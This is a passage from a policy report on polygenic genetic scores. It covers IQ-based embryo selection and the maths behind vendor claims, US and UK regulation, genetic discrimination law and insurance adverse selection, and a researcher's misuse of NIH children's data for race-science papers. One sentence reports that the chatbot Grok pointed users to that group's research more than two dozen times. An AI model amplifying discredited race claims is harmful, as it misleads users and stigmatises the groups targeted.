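A short formula shows how these figures fit together. If a score explains a share R² of the variation in IQ, then its spread across the population, in standard deviations of IQ, is √R². One couple's embryos differ less than strangers do. When parents' scores are unrelated, half of the variance in scores lies between families and half within them, so the spread among siblings is √(R²/2). The best of several random draws from a bell curve also lies a predictable distance above the average, about 1.16 standard deviations for five draws and 1.54 for ten. This gives:

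expected gain = expected maximum of n draws × √(R²/2)

Porneso puts the predictive power of such scores at about 10 per cent on average. With five embryos, the gain is 1.16 × √0.05 = 0.26 standard deviations, or about 4 IQ points. Nucleus reports that its model explains about 19 per cent. The table applies the formula to both figures.

| Embryos | Gain over an average embryo, R² = 0.10 | Gain over an average embryo, R² = 0.19 | Gap between best and worst, R² = 0.19 |
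|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 points | 2.6 points | 5.2 points |
| 5 | 3.9 points | 5.4 points | 10.8 points |
| 10 | 5.2 points | 7.1 points | 14.2 points |
| 20 | 6.3 points | 8.6 points | 17.3 points |

The formula reproduces the company's numbers almost exactly, so the arithmetic is sound. But the company compares the best embryo with the worst, which doubles the figure, because the worst is expected to score as far below average as the best scores above it. Without the service, a couple would pick without regard to IQ and, on average, get an average embryo. Komando cites an outside analysis that put the real advantage at close to 5 points, which is what the formula gives for five embryos using Nucleus's own estimate of accuracy.

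### What the formula leaves out

Lior Pachter, a computational biologist, objected that the 10.8-point figure assumes people do not choose partners who resemble them, which is false for cognitive traits. When partners have similar scores, their children's scores are more alike, so there is less to gain from choosing among embryos. If partners' scores correlated at 0.2, the share of variance within families would fall from 50 to 40 per cent, and the gap would shrink modestly, from 10.8 points to about 9.7.

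A larger reduction applies when researchers have measured a score's accuracy on unrelated people, because some of that accuracy reflects family background, which all of a couple's embryos share. The gain then falls by the same proportion as the score's effect does when researchers compare siblings. Okbay and colleagues' sibling results for cognitive performance would cut the 4-point estimate to about 3.2, and Lin and colleagues' twin results for general ability would cut it to between 2.0 and 2.3. Nucleus evaluated its model on about 40,000 siblings, which is the right kind of test, so its 19 per cent may not need this reduction. But the siblings were all of European ancestry, and the gain would probably be smaller for families of other ancestries.

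The formula also assumes that the top embryo becomes a baby. Many transfers fail, and the couple then has to use the next-ranked embryo. On Nucleus's figures, the second-best of five embryos is expected to be only 2.3 points above average, less than half the gain from the best. Porneso thinks the method works best with ten or more viable embryos, which makes it a poor fit for infertile couples, the people doctors developed IVF to help.

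Parents also can't usually find one embryo that scores best on every trait. If the scores for IQ and heart disease were unrelated, the embryo with the highest IQ score out of five would also have the lowest heart risk in only one family in five. Parents who weigh several traits will gain less on each than if they chose for that trait alone.

Even if the average gain is correct, one child's IQ is still hard to predict. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5 and Nucleus's 19 per cent is right, the chosen child's IQ would typically differ from the forecast by 9 or 10 points. On the same assumptions, if all five embryos became children, the one with the highest genetic score would have the highest IQ in a little under two families in five, compared with one in five for a random pick. Nobody has yet followed children born after this kind of selection to check these estimates.

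### Care for a child, or selection against kinds of people

Some philosophers see choosing an embryo as part of parents' usual efforts to give their children a good start. PET, a British fertility and genetics charity, describes the principle of procreative beneficence, which favours selecting the embryo likely to have the best life, judging by the available genetic information. It also reports on a study in which IVF patients and clinicians thought it natural for parents to prefer embryos with the lowest chance of disease or the highest chance of a desirable trait. Sadeghi takes a similar view, rejecting the word "eugenics" and describing his product as giving people information.

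The science writer Philip Ball thinks "eugenics" is the right word for choosing embryos by genetic score, as the title of Ball's (2026) article makes clear: *There is a word for this, and that word is 'eugenics'*. InfoVaticana, a Catholic news site, objects that the embryos parents pass over face indefinite freezing or destruction. That objection applies equally to testing embryos for a fatal childhood disease, and it will persuade only readers who give embryos a high moral status.

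Another objection, which does not depend on the status of embryos, is that a couple who reject an embryo because of its autism score are judging that a certain kind of person is worse to have. Other couples with the same report are likely to make the same judgement. PET notes that many people live with autism, depression and diabetes, and even flourish. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* notes that critics of sex selection have similarly argued that the practice may reinforce discrimination against women.

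The service is hard to describe as help for the child. Selection determines which embryo becomes a child without changing any embryo's DNA, so the child with the high score is no cleverer than that child would have been anyway. Choosing another embryo would have given the couple a different child. The parents are the ones who gain, because they get a child they prefer. Care for a future child can still be a reason to choose, since someone may reasonably want whichever child they have to be healthy. But this is a different kind of help from tutoring, which makes the same pupil better off.

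The objection about kinds of people also needs a sense of scale. The compulsory eugenics programmes of the twentieth century sterilised people against their will, and no authority compels anyone to buy an embryo score. IVF accounts for about 2 in every 100 American births, and only some of those parents buy scores that predict rather little. Private choices on this scale cannot noticeably change how many autistic people are born. They could matter more if the scores improved and parents began to feel that they had to use them, a pressure that Fechtel (2026) describes in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*

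People who can afford the service feel that pressure first, since a single IVF cycle costs tens of thousands of dollars. Live Science warns that better scores would widen the gap between rich and poor. The historian Emily Klancher Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, says technology elites are particularly keen on the service. UC Davis also cites a newspaper report of prices up to $50,000.

### What people approve of, and what they choose

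Surveys had suggested that the public distinguishes between screening embryos for illness and for other traits. In *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, a survey of about 1,400 people, 81 per cent approved of screening for cancer, 79 per cent for heart disease and 76 per cent for schizophrenia. Fewer approved of screening for physical or behavioural traits.

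Awad, Colombatto, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2026), in *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*, asked separately whether people want the information and what they do with it, two questions that such surveys combine. They asked 1,467 Americans about testing embryos for medical conditions, such as heart disease, and for non-medical traits, such as low intelligence and antisocial behaviour, then required them to choose between embryos. The journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*, accepted the design and analysis plan in October 2025, before the researchers collected any data, according to a press release from the Uehiro Oxford Institute (2026). The researchers therefore could not adjust their hypotheses to fit the results.

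As earlier surveys would predict, participants were more willing to test embryos for medical conditions than for non-medical traits, although 61 per cent were open to testing for non-medical traits, according to Dolan (2026) in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*. When they had to pick one of two embryos, however, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. Awad and colleagues found similar patterns among 623 people in China.

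The forced choice shows how people weigh information they already have, as a couple holding a company's report would. It does not show that they would have paid for the information. Participants were choosing for an imaginary family, and they were avoiding a risk of low IQ, whereas Nucleus advertises selection for high IQ. Julian Savulescu, a co-author, introduced the principle of procreative beneficence, but the fixed analysis plan limits how far any author's views could have shaped the findings.

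The result is awkward for regulators, because most countries regulate embryo testing by separating medical from non-medical traits, as NUS Medicine's *Embryo screening choices reveal a gap between attitudes and actions* (2026) points out. People may support that distinction in principle but ignore it when a single report shows both kinds of trait.

### American companies and British clinics

Few laws in the United States limit which embryos parents may select or why. Gaia Ghirardi, Arno Van Hootegem and Kathryn Paige Harden, whose book argues for using genetic data to reduce inequality, wrote in September 2026 that screening embryos for behavioural traits "is no longer speculative", since anyone in the country can pay for it. According to Live Science, there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before a company may sell it, and companies face few requirements to disclose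 the studies behind their services.

In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility doctors, advised clinics not to offer polygenic screening yet and said that selecting for traits such as intelligence lies outside reproductive medicine. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics has warned that the practice is moving too fast on too little evidence. These opinions may influence doctors, but they do not stop companies from selling scores directly to couples.

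The clearest enforcement so far concerns advertising. On 11 September 2026 the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the American advertising industry, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. It concluded that the company's evidence did not show it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) adds that the ruling also covered accuracy claims about disease risk, height and eye colour. Nucleus announced an appeal, and by November Sadeghi was promoting the 14 points. The Division can recommend changes but cannot fine anyone. Its ruling concerned what Nucleus said about the scores, so the company could comply in full and keep selling them.

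Customers would also struggle to sue. A federal judge in Colorado ruled for a fertility chain that patients had accused of deceptively marketing embryo tests, because none of them claimed that their own test was inaccurate or had caused a failed pregnancy, according to Law360's *Fertility Chain Beats Suit Alleging Bogus Embryo Test Claims*. That case did not involve polygenic scores, which would be even harder to challenge on those grounds. Nobody can measure the IQ of an embryo left frozen, and a forecast can be right on average even if a particular child does worse than predicted.

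In the United Kingdom, by contrast, clinics need a licence to test embryos, and they may test for an inherited condition only if the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, has approved it and put it on a published list. High intelligence is not a condition, so a British clinic cannot lawfully score embryos for it. This comes close to an institutional purpose test, because a licensed body does the testing for a stated purpose that is checked beforehand.

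That check covers what the clinic does with the cells, but the data can be kept after the test. A laboratory looking for a listed condition may read variants across the whole genome, and a company such as Nucleus needs only the resulting file to score the embryos. A British couple who obtained the file could have it scored abroad, then ask their clinic to transfer embryo number three without explaining why. The clinic would have carried out only the test its licence allowed. Professor Dusko Ilic argues that technology gives access to more information about embryos than is clinically useful, and asks where to draw the line (Ilic 2026, *Embryo testing*).

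### When the deployer is a family

A purpose test works only on a body that stands to lose something by lying, such as a clinic that could lose its licence. Parents have no licence, and few people would want an official to question them about why they prefer one embryo to another. Even if one did, the couple could give a lawful reason, since the same file may contain a heart-disease score that favours the same embryo.

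The findings of Awad and colleagues suggest that telling parents to disregard IQ scores would not work either. A government that wants to allow medical testing but prevent selection for intelligence therefore has to act before families see the scores. It could require laboratories to report only the variants relevant to a listed condition and delete the rest, or it could ban companies from selling scores for anything else. A sales ban binds only companies that the country's courts can reach. Deletion would work against foreign companies too, but it would destroy data that might later help a doctor treat the child.

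Another argument for deletion is that parents will otherwise keep a genetic profile of their child after the birth. The child never agreed to have the profile made, and may grow up with parents who paid thousands of dollars for a forecast of how clever their child would be.

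## Genetic discrimination law: doctors may use the score, insurers and employers may not

A child whose parents keep such a profile will one day see doctors, apply for jobs and buy insurance. In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) restricts how genetic information is used. A laboratory may calculate a genetic score and a doctor may act on it, but a health insurer or an employer may not act on it.

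### One score, three readers

*Polygenic disease risk scoring and genetic non-discrimination* (Park, Baruch and Cohen, 2026) describes a hypothetical 30-year-old, Alicia, who works in a chemical factory and feels well. She takes a genetic test at her doctor's suggestion, and her polygenic score indicates a much higher risk of a lung-scarring disease than other people her age have. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) lets the doctor order the test and use the result to plan her care. Her health insurer may not refuse her or raise her premium because of it. If the factory learns of the score and fires her for it, she probably has a case under GINA.

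The law's definition of genetic information covers a person's own genetic tests, their relatives' tests, and their relatives' illnesses. Asking on a form whether an applicant's mother had cancer therefore counts as asking for genetic information, even if nobody's DNA has been tested.

GINA applies to health insurers and to employers with at least 15 staff. It forbids them to base decisions on genetic information and restricts how they may obtain it. An employer may not request, require or buy it. The ban on asking is easier to enforce than the ban on using the information. A lawyer can prove that a company asked about a relative's illness by producing the form containing the question, but needs evidence of a manager's reasons to prove that the manager turned someone down because of that illness.

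GINA has exceptions. A health insurer may ask for a test when it needs the result to decide whether to cover something. Employers may collect family history in a few narrow circumstances, including some wellness programmes under strict limits. The law also stops applying once a disease has "manifested", meaning that a doctor could diagnose it without relying mainly on genetic information. If Alicia develops the lung disease, she has to rely on other laws.

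GINA restricts a type of data, so it may not apply when the same prediction is made from other data. An employer who estimated Alicia's risk from her age, weight and smoking would not be using genetic information, even if the estimate was just as accurate. Many newer medical scores combine genetic and other data. Park and colleagues argue that GINA covers any score with a genetic component, but the statute does not address the question, and they suggest that Congress settle it.

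### Why Congress passed it

Congress passed GINA almost unanimously, mainly because it worried that fear of discrimination would keep people from taking useful tests and joining medical research. That fear had some basis in the 1970s, when American employers, schools and insurers discriminated against people over their sickle-cell status.

This reason for the law holds even if discrimination is rare. Someone who believes they could lose their job over a test result has a reason to skip the test, even if no employer would ever look at it. The ban on using results to exclude people was meant to make it possible to use them to help, by letting doctors tell patients that the results could not be used against them.

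Doctors can only partly promise patients that a genetic score won't be used against them. *Future implications of polygenic risk scores for life insurance underwriting* (Yanes, Tiller and colleagues, 2024) reports that fear of discrimination still deters people from testing and from research. A patient who takes a test has the result for life, and has to consider every institution that might later ask for it. In the US, GINA covers only two of these, health insurers and employers.

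### Life insurers, schools and lenders

GINA does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. An older British study, *Psychosocial impact of breast/ovarian (BRCA1/2) cancer-predictive genetic testing*, gives an idea of what can happen when insurers may use a test result. It followed women who had tested positive for mutations that greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Within a year, 13 of them (20 per cent) had had trouble with insurance. Three could not get life insurance, and in three cases an insurer refused to pay for surgery that would have reduced the risk.

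That study looked at a small group with unusually serious results. The wider evidence is mixed. In the review *Genetic discrimination and life insurance*, 48 per cent of the studies concluded that discrimination happened but was rare, while 42 per cent found grounds for serious concern. Huntington's disease, a single-gene disorder, came up often in the second group.

American states can go further than GINA, and many have rules for these other insurers. But Yanes and colleagues note that most of these states let insurers use genetic information if the customer consents or the insurer can justify it with statistics. The laws may also fail to cover scores for behaviour. *The Legal Uncertainties of Sociogenomic Polygenic Scores* (Callier and Prince, 2024) describes a life insurer that charges an applicant more because her DNA suggests that she takes risks. Some state laws define genetic information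 as variants associated with a disease or disorder, so a score for willingness to take risks might not count.

GINA's definition of a genetic test does not mention disease, so the law seems to apply to an employer who ranks applicants by their genetic scores for education. But Park and colleagues quote an interpretation under which genetic information must "be predictive or communicate actual medical risk". An employer could then argue that the law does not cover education scores because they have nothing to do with medicine.

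Callier and Prince present such corporate uses as possibilities and don't describe a company that has adopted one. Most companies have little reason to use genetic scores. An employer can read an applicant's years of education on the application, which is far more accurate than a genetic score, and a car insurer can check a driving record. But an insurer setting a price for an 18-year-old has no driving record to check, and the genetic score for risk tolerance is associated with speeding.

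GINA doesn't cover schools either, and no other federal law directly protects pupils from genetic discrimination. In 2012 a school district in Palo Alto, California, moved Cole Chadam to another school because he carried genetic markers for cystic fibrosis. He had no symptoms, but another pupil had the disease, and the district was trying to follow advice that people with cystic fibrosis should keep apart because they can pass dangerous lung bacteria to each other. His family sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a federal appeals court let the case proceed, and the two sides settled. Callier and Prince doubt that a pupil placed in a lower class because of a low education score could use the same act, since such a score is hard to describe as a physical or mental impairment. In many states, then, no law would stop a school from sorting pupils by DNA. California is an exception because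 its genetic discrimination law covers education.

### No right to help

Park and colleagues also imagine Barry, a construction worker whose polygenic score shows a high risk of heart disease. He has no symptoms, but avoiding the most stressful tasks would lower his risk, so he asks his employer to change his duties. The employer refuses, and Barry has no legal remedy. GINA does not require employers to adjust anyone's work. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires this only for people with a disability, and one appeals court has held that a mutation that merely predisposes someone to illness is not a disability.

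The law therefore stops Barry's employer from firing him over his score but doesn't require the employer to act on it. Asking for help also carries a risk. Charlie, the third example, has mild breathlessness and a high score for the lung disease. He reveals the score to explain why he needs to work away from irritants, and soon afterwards his employer fires him, citing poor performance. GINA protects Charlie only if he can prove that the score was the real reason.

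### What enforcement has found

A worker who suspects a breach of GINA can file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination. The EEOC received 245 GINA charges in fiscal year 2011, the first full year under the law, and none had gone to court when it published the figure. The number was 257 in 2015, or 0.3 per cent of all charges (Insurance Journal, 2016). It stayed between 206 and 238 from 2016 to 2019, then rose to 440 in 2020, according to the EEOC's *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data* (2021). It was 444 in 2022, according to Lathrop GPM's *EEOC FY2022 Statistics Released*.

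From 2016 to 2020 the EEOC closed 1,350 charges that included a GINA claim. Each year it closed more than half for lack of reasonable cause, which does not establish that the employer had obeyed the law. About one in five charges brought the worker some benefit or a finding in their favour. Payments came to roughly $2.8 million over the five years, less than 0.2 per cent of the money the agency recovered, and some of that $2.8 million may have been for other claims in the same charges.

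Lawsuits are even rarer. The EEOC began filing them in 2013, and an early defendant, the home care agency BNV, paid $125,000 to settle. According to DeGroff, Scroggins and colleagues (2024), the EEOC brought its first GINA case in several years in the 2024 fiscal year. By the end of that year, GINA claims appeared in 1.8 per cent of its 111 suits, which works out at two, based on figures in Resourceful Finance Pro's *EEOC Recovered Nearly $700M, Prevailed in 97% of Cases in FY 2024*.

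The latest case is typical. On 25 June 2026 the EEOC (2026) announced a suit against Dana Sealing Manufacturing, which makes car parts in Danville, Kentucky. The agency alleges that from at least January 2022 until October 2024 the company required applicants to say, in a pre-employment medical examination, whether their parents, grandparents or siblings had had conditions such as cancer, diabetes or mental illness. The company told HR Dive that it is committed to complying with the law and could not comment on the details.

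Illinois has its own Genetic Information Privacy Act, and workers there have brought class actions under it without waiting for the EEOC. HR Dive reports that Amazon settled one that also concerned the physical exam it asked potential recruits to take.

Family history comes up so often partly because employers have long asked about it. Many medical questionnaires include it, and a company can break the law by using an old form without thinking about genetics. The violation is also easy to prove, because every applicant has seen the form and the company cannot deny what it asks. Employers seldom receive DNA results, and GINA gives them good reason to avoid doing so.

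The low number of charges may mean that GINA has kept genetic data out of hiring almost entirely, and employers had little to gain from the data anyway. But every applicant could see Dana Sealing's questionnaire, and if the EEOC is right, it was still in use for almost three years. An applicant rejected because of a DNA score would not have known, and so would have had no reason to file a charge. The number of charges is therefore some evidence of how common open breaches are, but almost none of how common hidden ones are. To find hidden breaches, an inspector would have to examine the data that companies buy and hold.

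The EEOC has few people to do that. SGR Law's *The EEOC's FY 2025 Performance Report* records that the number of EEOC field attorneys fell from 186 to 159 in a year, and that the agency filed 94 suits of all kinds.

### The insurers' argument

Insurers object that a ban leads to adverse selection because it leaves customers knowing more about their risk than the company does. People who know they are at high risk buy more cover and people who know they are at low risk buy less, which raises the price for everyone who stays insured.

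Suppose 1,000 people aged 35 want a policy that pays $100,000 if they fall seriously ill before 65. The risk is 4 per cent for 900 of them and 14 per cent for the other 100. If nobody knows who is in which group, the insurer expects 50 claims and, leaving aside its costs and any interest, has to charge each person $5,000 in total to cover them.

Now everyone takes a DNA test that the insurer is not allowed to see. The low-risk customers learn that they are paying $5,000 for cover worth $4,000 on average. If half of them leave, the insurer expects 32 claims from 550 customers and has to charge about $5,820. If half of the remaining 450 low-risk customers then leave, the price reaches about $7,080. In the worst case, only the 100 high-risk people are left, paying $14,000 each. The process can stop at any stage, because many people are willing to pay more than their expected claims for the security.

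The size of this effect depends on how many people learn something important about their risk. If one customer in 1,000 carried a gene that made illness certain, and the rest had a 5 per cent risk, the price would be about $5,095. The others would be overpaying by 2 per cent, which would drive few of them away. This helps explain why two experts hired by Canada's privacy commissioner before that country's ban predicted a negligible effect on the market in the medium term. They modelled the genetic tests available at the time, and neither modelled polygenic scores. However, a 2016 study of six conditions predicted severe adverse selection even for rare mutations.

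Polygenic scores are different because everyone has one. Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér (2024), in *Genetic prediction and adverse selection*, estimated the effect using DNA and health records from nearly 500,000 people in Britain. They studied critical illness insurance, which pays a lump sum on diagnosis of a listed disease, and assumed that customers knew their scores while insurers saw only ordinary risk factors such as age and lifestyle.

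Judged on the ordinary risk factors, for example, a large group of men each have a risk of about 5 per cent of prostate cancer by age 65, so insurers would put them in one class and charge them the same. With today's genetic scores, a fifth of these men would learn that their risk is below about 2 per cent, and another fifth that it is above about 8 per cent. With the scores that the researchers expect in future, on their cautious assumption, the risk would range from 0.4 per cent at the 5th percentile to 16.5 per cent at the 95th.

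To judge whether a market could survive this, the researchers calculated an implicit tax, which measures how much riskier the average buyer is than a buyer close to leaving. In the example above, the low-risk customers face a tax of about 25 per cent. For a policy covering six diseases in men, the tax was 31 per cent with today's scores, similar to markets that have survived. With future scores it was between 54 and 244 per cent, depending on how much of the risk the scores capture, and the upper part of that range is well above anything seen in functioning markets. In a separate model of a heart disease policy, the share of people buying fell from 30 per cent to 21 per cent with today's scores, and to zero with future ones.

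Yanes and colleagues argued that selection would matter less with polygenic scores, because everyone has a high score for some diseases and a low one for others. The results for the six-disease policy partly support this. With today's scores, covering six diseases instead of prostate cancer alone roughly halves the implicit tax. But selection would still be a problem if the scores improve as much as Azevedo and colleagues expect.

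Their most alarming results also assume that everybody takes a test. If only 10 per cent did, there would be little selection however good the scores became. Most people have never had a polygenic score for disease, which fits with the continued growth of the critical illness market. Life insurance also looks safer for now, because genetic scores predict lifespan poorly.

People who learn their genetic risk sometimes change their insurance. In one American trial, researchers told some participants whether they carried a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Within a year, 16.7 per cent of carriers had changed their long-term care insurance, compared with 1.9 per cent of non-carriers, according to *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers*. The trial found no difference for health, life or disability insurance. Alzheimer's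 patients often need years of paid care, so people seem to buy cover that fits the illness they fear. Azevedo and colleagues cite a study in which people with the Huntington's mutation were five times as likely to own long-term care insurance.

The insurers have described a real mechanism, adverse selection, but it has not yet done much damage. *Should Australia Ban the Use of Genetic Test Results in Life Insurance?* argues that a 2017 actuarial report predicting adverse selection in Australia relied on worst-case assumptions. *Japanese insurers' attitudes toward adverse selection and genetic discrimination* (Iida and Muto, 2020) reports a survey of 100 insurance employees, and interviews with nine of them, at a time when Japan had no rules on the subject. The employees' worries about adverse selection were vague, and were more about fairness between customers than about profits.

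If better scores and wider testing did make adverse selection a serious problem, one remedy would be to let insurers see the results. Another would be a scheme that includes everyone, as Harden wants, because adverse selection happens only when low-risk people can leave.

### Life insurance rules outside the United States

Other countries have extended their rules to life insurance, with more or less force.

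| Country | Form of the rule | When a life insurer may require a genetic result |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Act of Parliament, 2017 | Never |
| Australia, 2019 to October 2026 | Industry's own moratorium | For death cover above A$500,000 |
| Australia, since 8 October 2026 | Act of Parliament | Never |
| United Kingdom | Agreement between government and insurers | For Huntington's disease only, and life cover above £500,000 |
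| New Zealand | None | No legal limit |

Canada's law also covers more parties than GINA, which applies to two kinds of institution. The Canadian act prohibits anyone, including insurers, lenders and landlords, from requiring a genetic test or disclosure of its result as a condition of providing goods or services or entering a contract.

The policy-size thresholds in Britain and in Australia's old moratorium are a response to adverse selection. Someone who knows they will probably die young can cost an insurer the most by buying a very large policy, so the insurer may ask about genetic test results for large policies but has to accept the risk on ordinary ones.

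Australia has decided that insurers could not be left to run this compromise themselves. A 2023 report from Monash University found the industry's voluntary moratorium inadequate, and Parliament passed a ban on 1 April 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026) explains how the ban works. Insurers may not solicit or use genetic information when deciding whether to offer life insurance or on what terms. Soliciting includes asking for a person's complete medical records, which might contain a test result. A breach can lead to civil penalties and a criminal charge that does not require proof of intent. Customers can complain to a financial ombudsman. Insurers may still use a doctor's diagnosis, even one that a genetic test helped establish.

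The law has been in force for only two months, so it has no enforcement record yet. It should be easier to enforce than GINA, because life insurers put their questions on application forms, which a regulator can read. The government has to review the ban after five years. By then, more Australians may know their scores, and any adverse selection should be easier to see.

One exception could weaken the ban. An insurer may use a genetic result that a customer volunteers, with written consent, if it does not make the terms worse. The Australian Treasury's *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2026) presents this as a freedom that the ban preserves, and for customers with reassuring results it is one. But if low-risk customers get cheaper cover by showing their scores, the price for everyone else has to rise. *Personalized health predictions challenge existing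 insurance frameworks* warns that the prospect of a lower premium could pressure people to take a test they would rather not have. Customers who refuse to be tested, or who keep a bad result private, would then pay more, although no insurer had asked for genetic information.

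## Research data released for approved purposes only: the US children's brain study

Genetic discrimination law controls what insurers and employers do with a person's test result, while other rules protect the data that volunteers give to research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, lets outside researchers reuse DNA and health records from earlier studies if they state a purpose and NIH approves it. The best-documented breach began in 2018, when a professor asked for children's data to study one subject. The professor then published on another.

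### Who can get the data

NIH runs or supports 28 collections of human genetic data and restricts access to 21 of them, according to *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Researchers remove names, dates of birth and other identifiers before depositing the data.

NIMH (2026), the mental health institute within NIH, publishes the agreement for its own archive. The lead applicant must be a permanent employee of a research institution, at the level of a professor or senior researcher, so graduate students do not qualify. Applicants describe their planned research, name everyone who will handle the data and certify that their statements are true. An official who can legally bind the institution also signs. Both promise not to share the data with anyone outside the agreement, to report any breach within 24 hours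 and to destroy every copy when access ends. Access lasts a year, and to renew it, researchers must report what they have done and published.

Before the research begins, a committee at NIH reads a description of it, checks that the stated purpose fits what the volunteers consented to, and considers whether the research could lead to discrimination against individuals or groups. NIH received about 47,200 requests in the 2023 fiscal year, roughly 190 per working day, and approved about 78 per cent. Approved researchers can download the data from most collections, and NIH learns what they did with it mainly from their own yearly reports.

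### Three applications and a paper on race

In March 2018 Bryan Pesta, a tenured professor at Cleveland State University in Ohio, discussed a project on race and IQ with John Fuerst, a graduate student. They wanted data on some 9,500 children in Philadelphia who had given DNA and taken cognitive tests. Their group believed that NIH would refuse a study of race and intelligence. Mike McIntire's New York Times article *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (2026) quotes an email in which Fuerst called a focus on gender differences "a sneaky way" to get the data.

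In *Pesta v. Cleveland State University*, the federal appeals judge Helene White describes the three applications Pesta made that year. In April he proposed to study differences in cognitive ability between the sexes. In July he asked to study whether ancestry predicts mental health. In September he proposed to compare methods of building polygenic scores for education and schizophrenia, to see how the methods affect the scores' accuracy across ancestries. Such scores transfer poorly between ancestries, which is a real scientific problem, so a committee had little reason to doubt the proposal.

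That same September, Pesta asked his university for a paid sabbatical to study why some people "and groups of people" are smarter than others, and whether ancestry predicts cognitive ability. The university, which was a party to the data agreements, approved the sabbatical. His request gave it a frank description of the project that NIH did not have.

In the paper, published on 30 August 2019, Pesta, Fuerst, Jordan Lasker and the Danish blogger Emil Kirkegaard reported that, among people of mixed race, those with more European ancestry scored higher on cognitive tests, and concluded that genes were probably part of the reason. Their only measure of the children's social and economic circumstances was their parents' education. In the United States, ancestry is correlated with wealth, schooling and discrimination, so a correlation between ancestry and test scores cannot show that genes cause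 the difference in scores.

Other scientists, including Kevin Bird, complained. On 19 September 2019 NIH told Pesta to "immediately cease all work" on the Philadelphia data and asked him to explain himself. In May 2021 NIH found that he had done research outside the mental health application, had uploaded children's genetic data to an unapproved online service that predicts skin, hair and eye colour, and had failed to report the 2019 paper when renewing his access. He had filed that renewal one day before the paper came out.

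NIH suspended Pesta's access to its restricted data for three years, the most severe penalty it had imposed up to then. When he appealed, NIH cited further violations because Fuerst apparently still had some of the data and refused to destroy them. The university dismissed Pesta in February 2022.

Pesta denies misleading NIH. His lawyer, Frederick Kelly (2026), asked the Supreme Court to take the case in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. Kelly argued that NIH had punished Pesta under the mental health application for work that the application on scoring methods allowed. The scoring application did mention intelligence and proposed separate analyses of White and African-American children. White answered that the application described a comparison of methods, whereas the paper drew conclusions about the causes of racial differences. Pesta had also admitted to NIH in 2019 that he had not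 yet written anything on methods.

White's reading is better, but the distinction is hard to enforce. Both projects need the same children's DNA and test results, and much of the analysis overlaps. They differ in the question the researcher is trying to answer, and a committee can learn that only from the researcher.

### A second set of children's data

The NIH-funded Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study has followed more than 11,000 American children since 2015, using brain scans, tests and DNA samples. The study's publicity included a cartoon of a Black child who felt good that scientists were keeping the information safe.

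NIH approved Pesta's request for the ABCD data about a year after ordering him to stop work on the Philadelphia data, and while still investigating him. When McIntire asked why, NIH did not answer. Kelly stresses that NIH had also renewed one of Pesta's earlier approvals in December 2019.

The 2021 suspension covered both studies, but the group kept publishing papers. By January 2026 it had used ABCD data in at least 16 papers claiming biological evidence for racial differences in intelligence. Fuerst's co-authors included a professor in Russia and a freelance researcher in China, neither of whom was eligible for the data. Lasker posted a chart on X, citing the ABCD Study, to support a claim that White people have bigger brains than Black people. The post got 670,000 views. Grok, the chatbot on X, referred users to the group's research more than two dozen times in January 2026.

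Pesta lost his job and his access to the data. His colleagues had no NIH approval of their own to lose, and they were not professors at Cleveland State. When university investigators asked whether Fuerst had copied data from the computer in Pesta's home, Pesta could not say for certain.

### What the study's scientists dispute

McIntire wrote that the scientists had not kept the children's data safe. In the ABCD Study's *Good open science improves the lives of America’s youth*, the scientists reply that users never receive names or dates of birth and that nobody breached confidential information. They accept that Pesta gave NIH misleading information and shared data with an unauthorised person.

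The scientists also object that McIntire credited Pesta with 16 articles when Pesta had published none from ABCD data. But McIntire attributes the 16 papers to the group, and the scientists agree that the person who received the data from Pesta went on to post such material, so the two accounts are closer than the objection suggests.

The remaining disagreement is about what "safe" means. Removing names stops a stranger from finding out which child had which score, but people can still use the scores to rank racial groups. A Black teenager in the study can come across a chart, based partly on their own test results, that presents Black people as less intelligent, even though nobody knows that the teenager took part.

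The study's leaders decided not to tell families about the misuse because they feared causing distress and giving the claims more attention. Several families told McIntire that they would never have joined if they had known how people could use the data. After his article appeared, the researchers wrote to participants. The ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* says that NIH notified the university "swiftly" when it discovered the misuse, but does not mention that NIH had granted the access while the applicant was under investigation.

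### A refusal in Britain

UK Biobank holds genetic and health data on half a million British volunteers and checks that applicants are genuine researchers working to improve public health. It refused Kirkegaard and his Human Diversity Foundation, saying they were "not bona fide researchers". NIH's eligibility rules would also have kept Kirkegaard out if the group had not included a professor.

It is unclear whether the British refusal kept the data from the group. The anti-racism organisation Hope Not Hate secretly recorded members of the foundation in 2023, and its *Read our full investigation about PolygenX* quotes one of them as saying that the research team had "managed to get access to the UK Biobank". Digital Health's *UK Biobank refutes claim that ‘race science’ group accessed data* (2024) reports that UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, said an investigation had found no evidence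 that unapproved researchers could get the data. UK Biobank also says that Kirkegaard had previously claimed to have access while still trying to obtain it. The recordings do not prove that the group had the data, because the speaker could have been mistaken or trying to mislead. But if an approved researcher had privately passed on a copy, UK Biobank might have no record of it.

Hope Not Hate also reported that Heliospect, a company whose founder created a service predicting the IQ of embryos, had access to UK Biobank. UK Biobank's account describes Kirkegaard's group as a refused applicant, but does not describe Heliospect that way. This raises the question of how broadly health research can be defined as a purpose.

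### Why 63 incidents is a minimum

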